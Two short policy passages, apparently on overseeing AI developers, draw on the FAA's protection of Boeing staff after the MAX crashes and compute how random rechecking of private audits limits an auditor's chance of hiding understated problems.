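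A regulator that relies on a company's staff can try to protect them from interference. After the MAX crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf, gave them FAA advisers to consult, and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised this group in a way that reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through decisions about pay and layoffs.

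A public authority needs fewer experts to recheck a sample of private audits than to carry out every audit itself. If it repeats one audit in ten, chosen at random, an auditor who understates problems in ten reports has a 35 per cent chance that none of them is rechecked. If officials recognise only half of the understated reports they recheck, the auditor's chance of getting away with all ten rises to 60 per cent. Because there are only a few leading AI developers, the authority could repeat a larger share of the audits.
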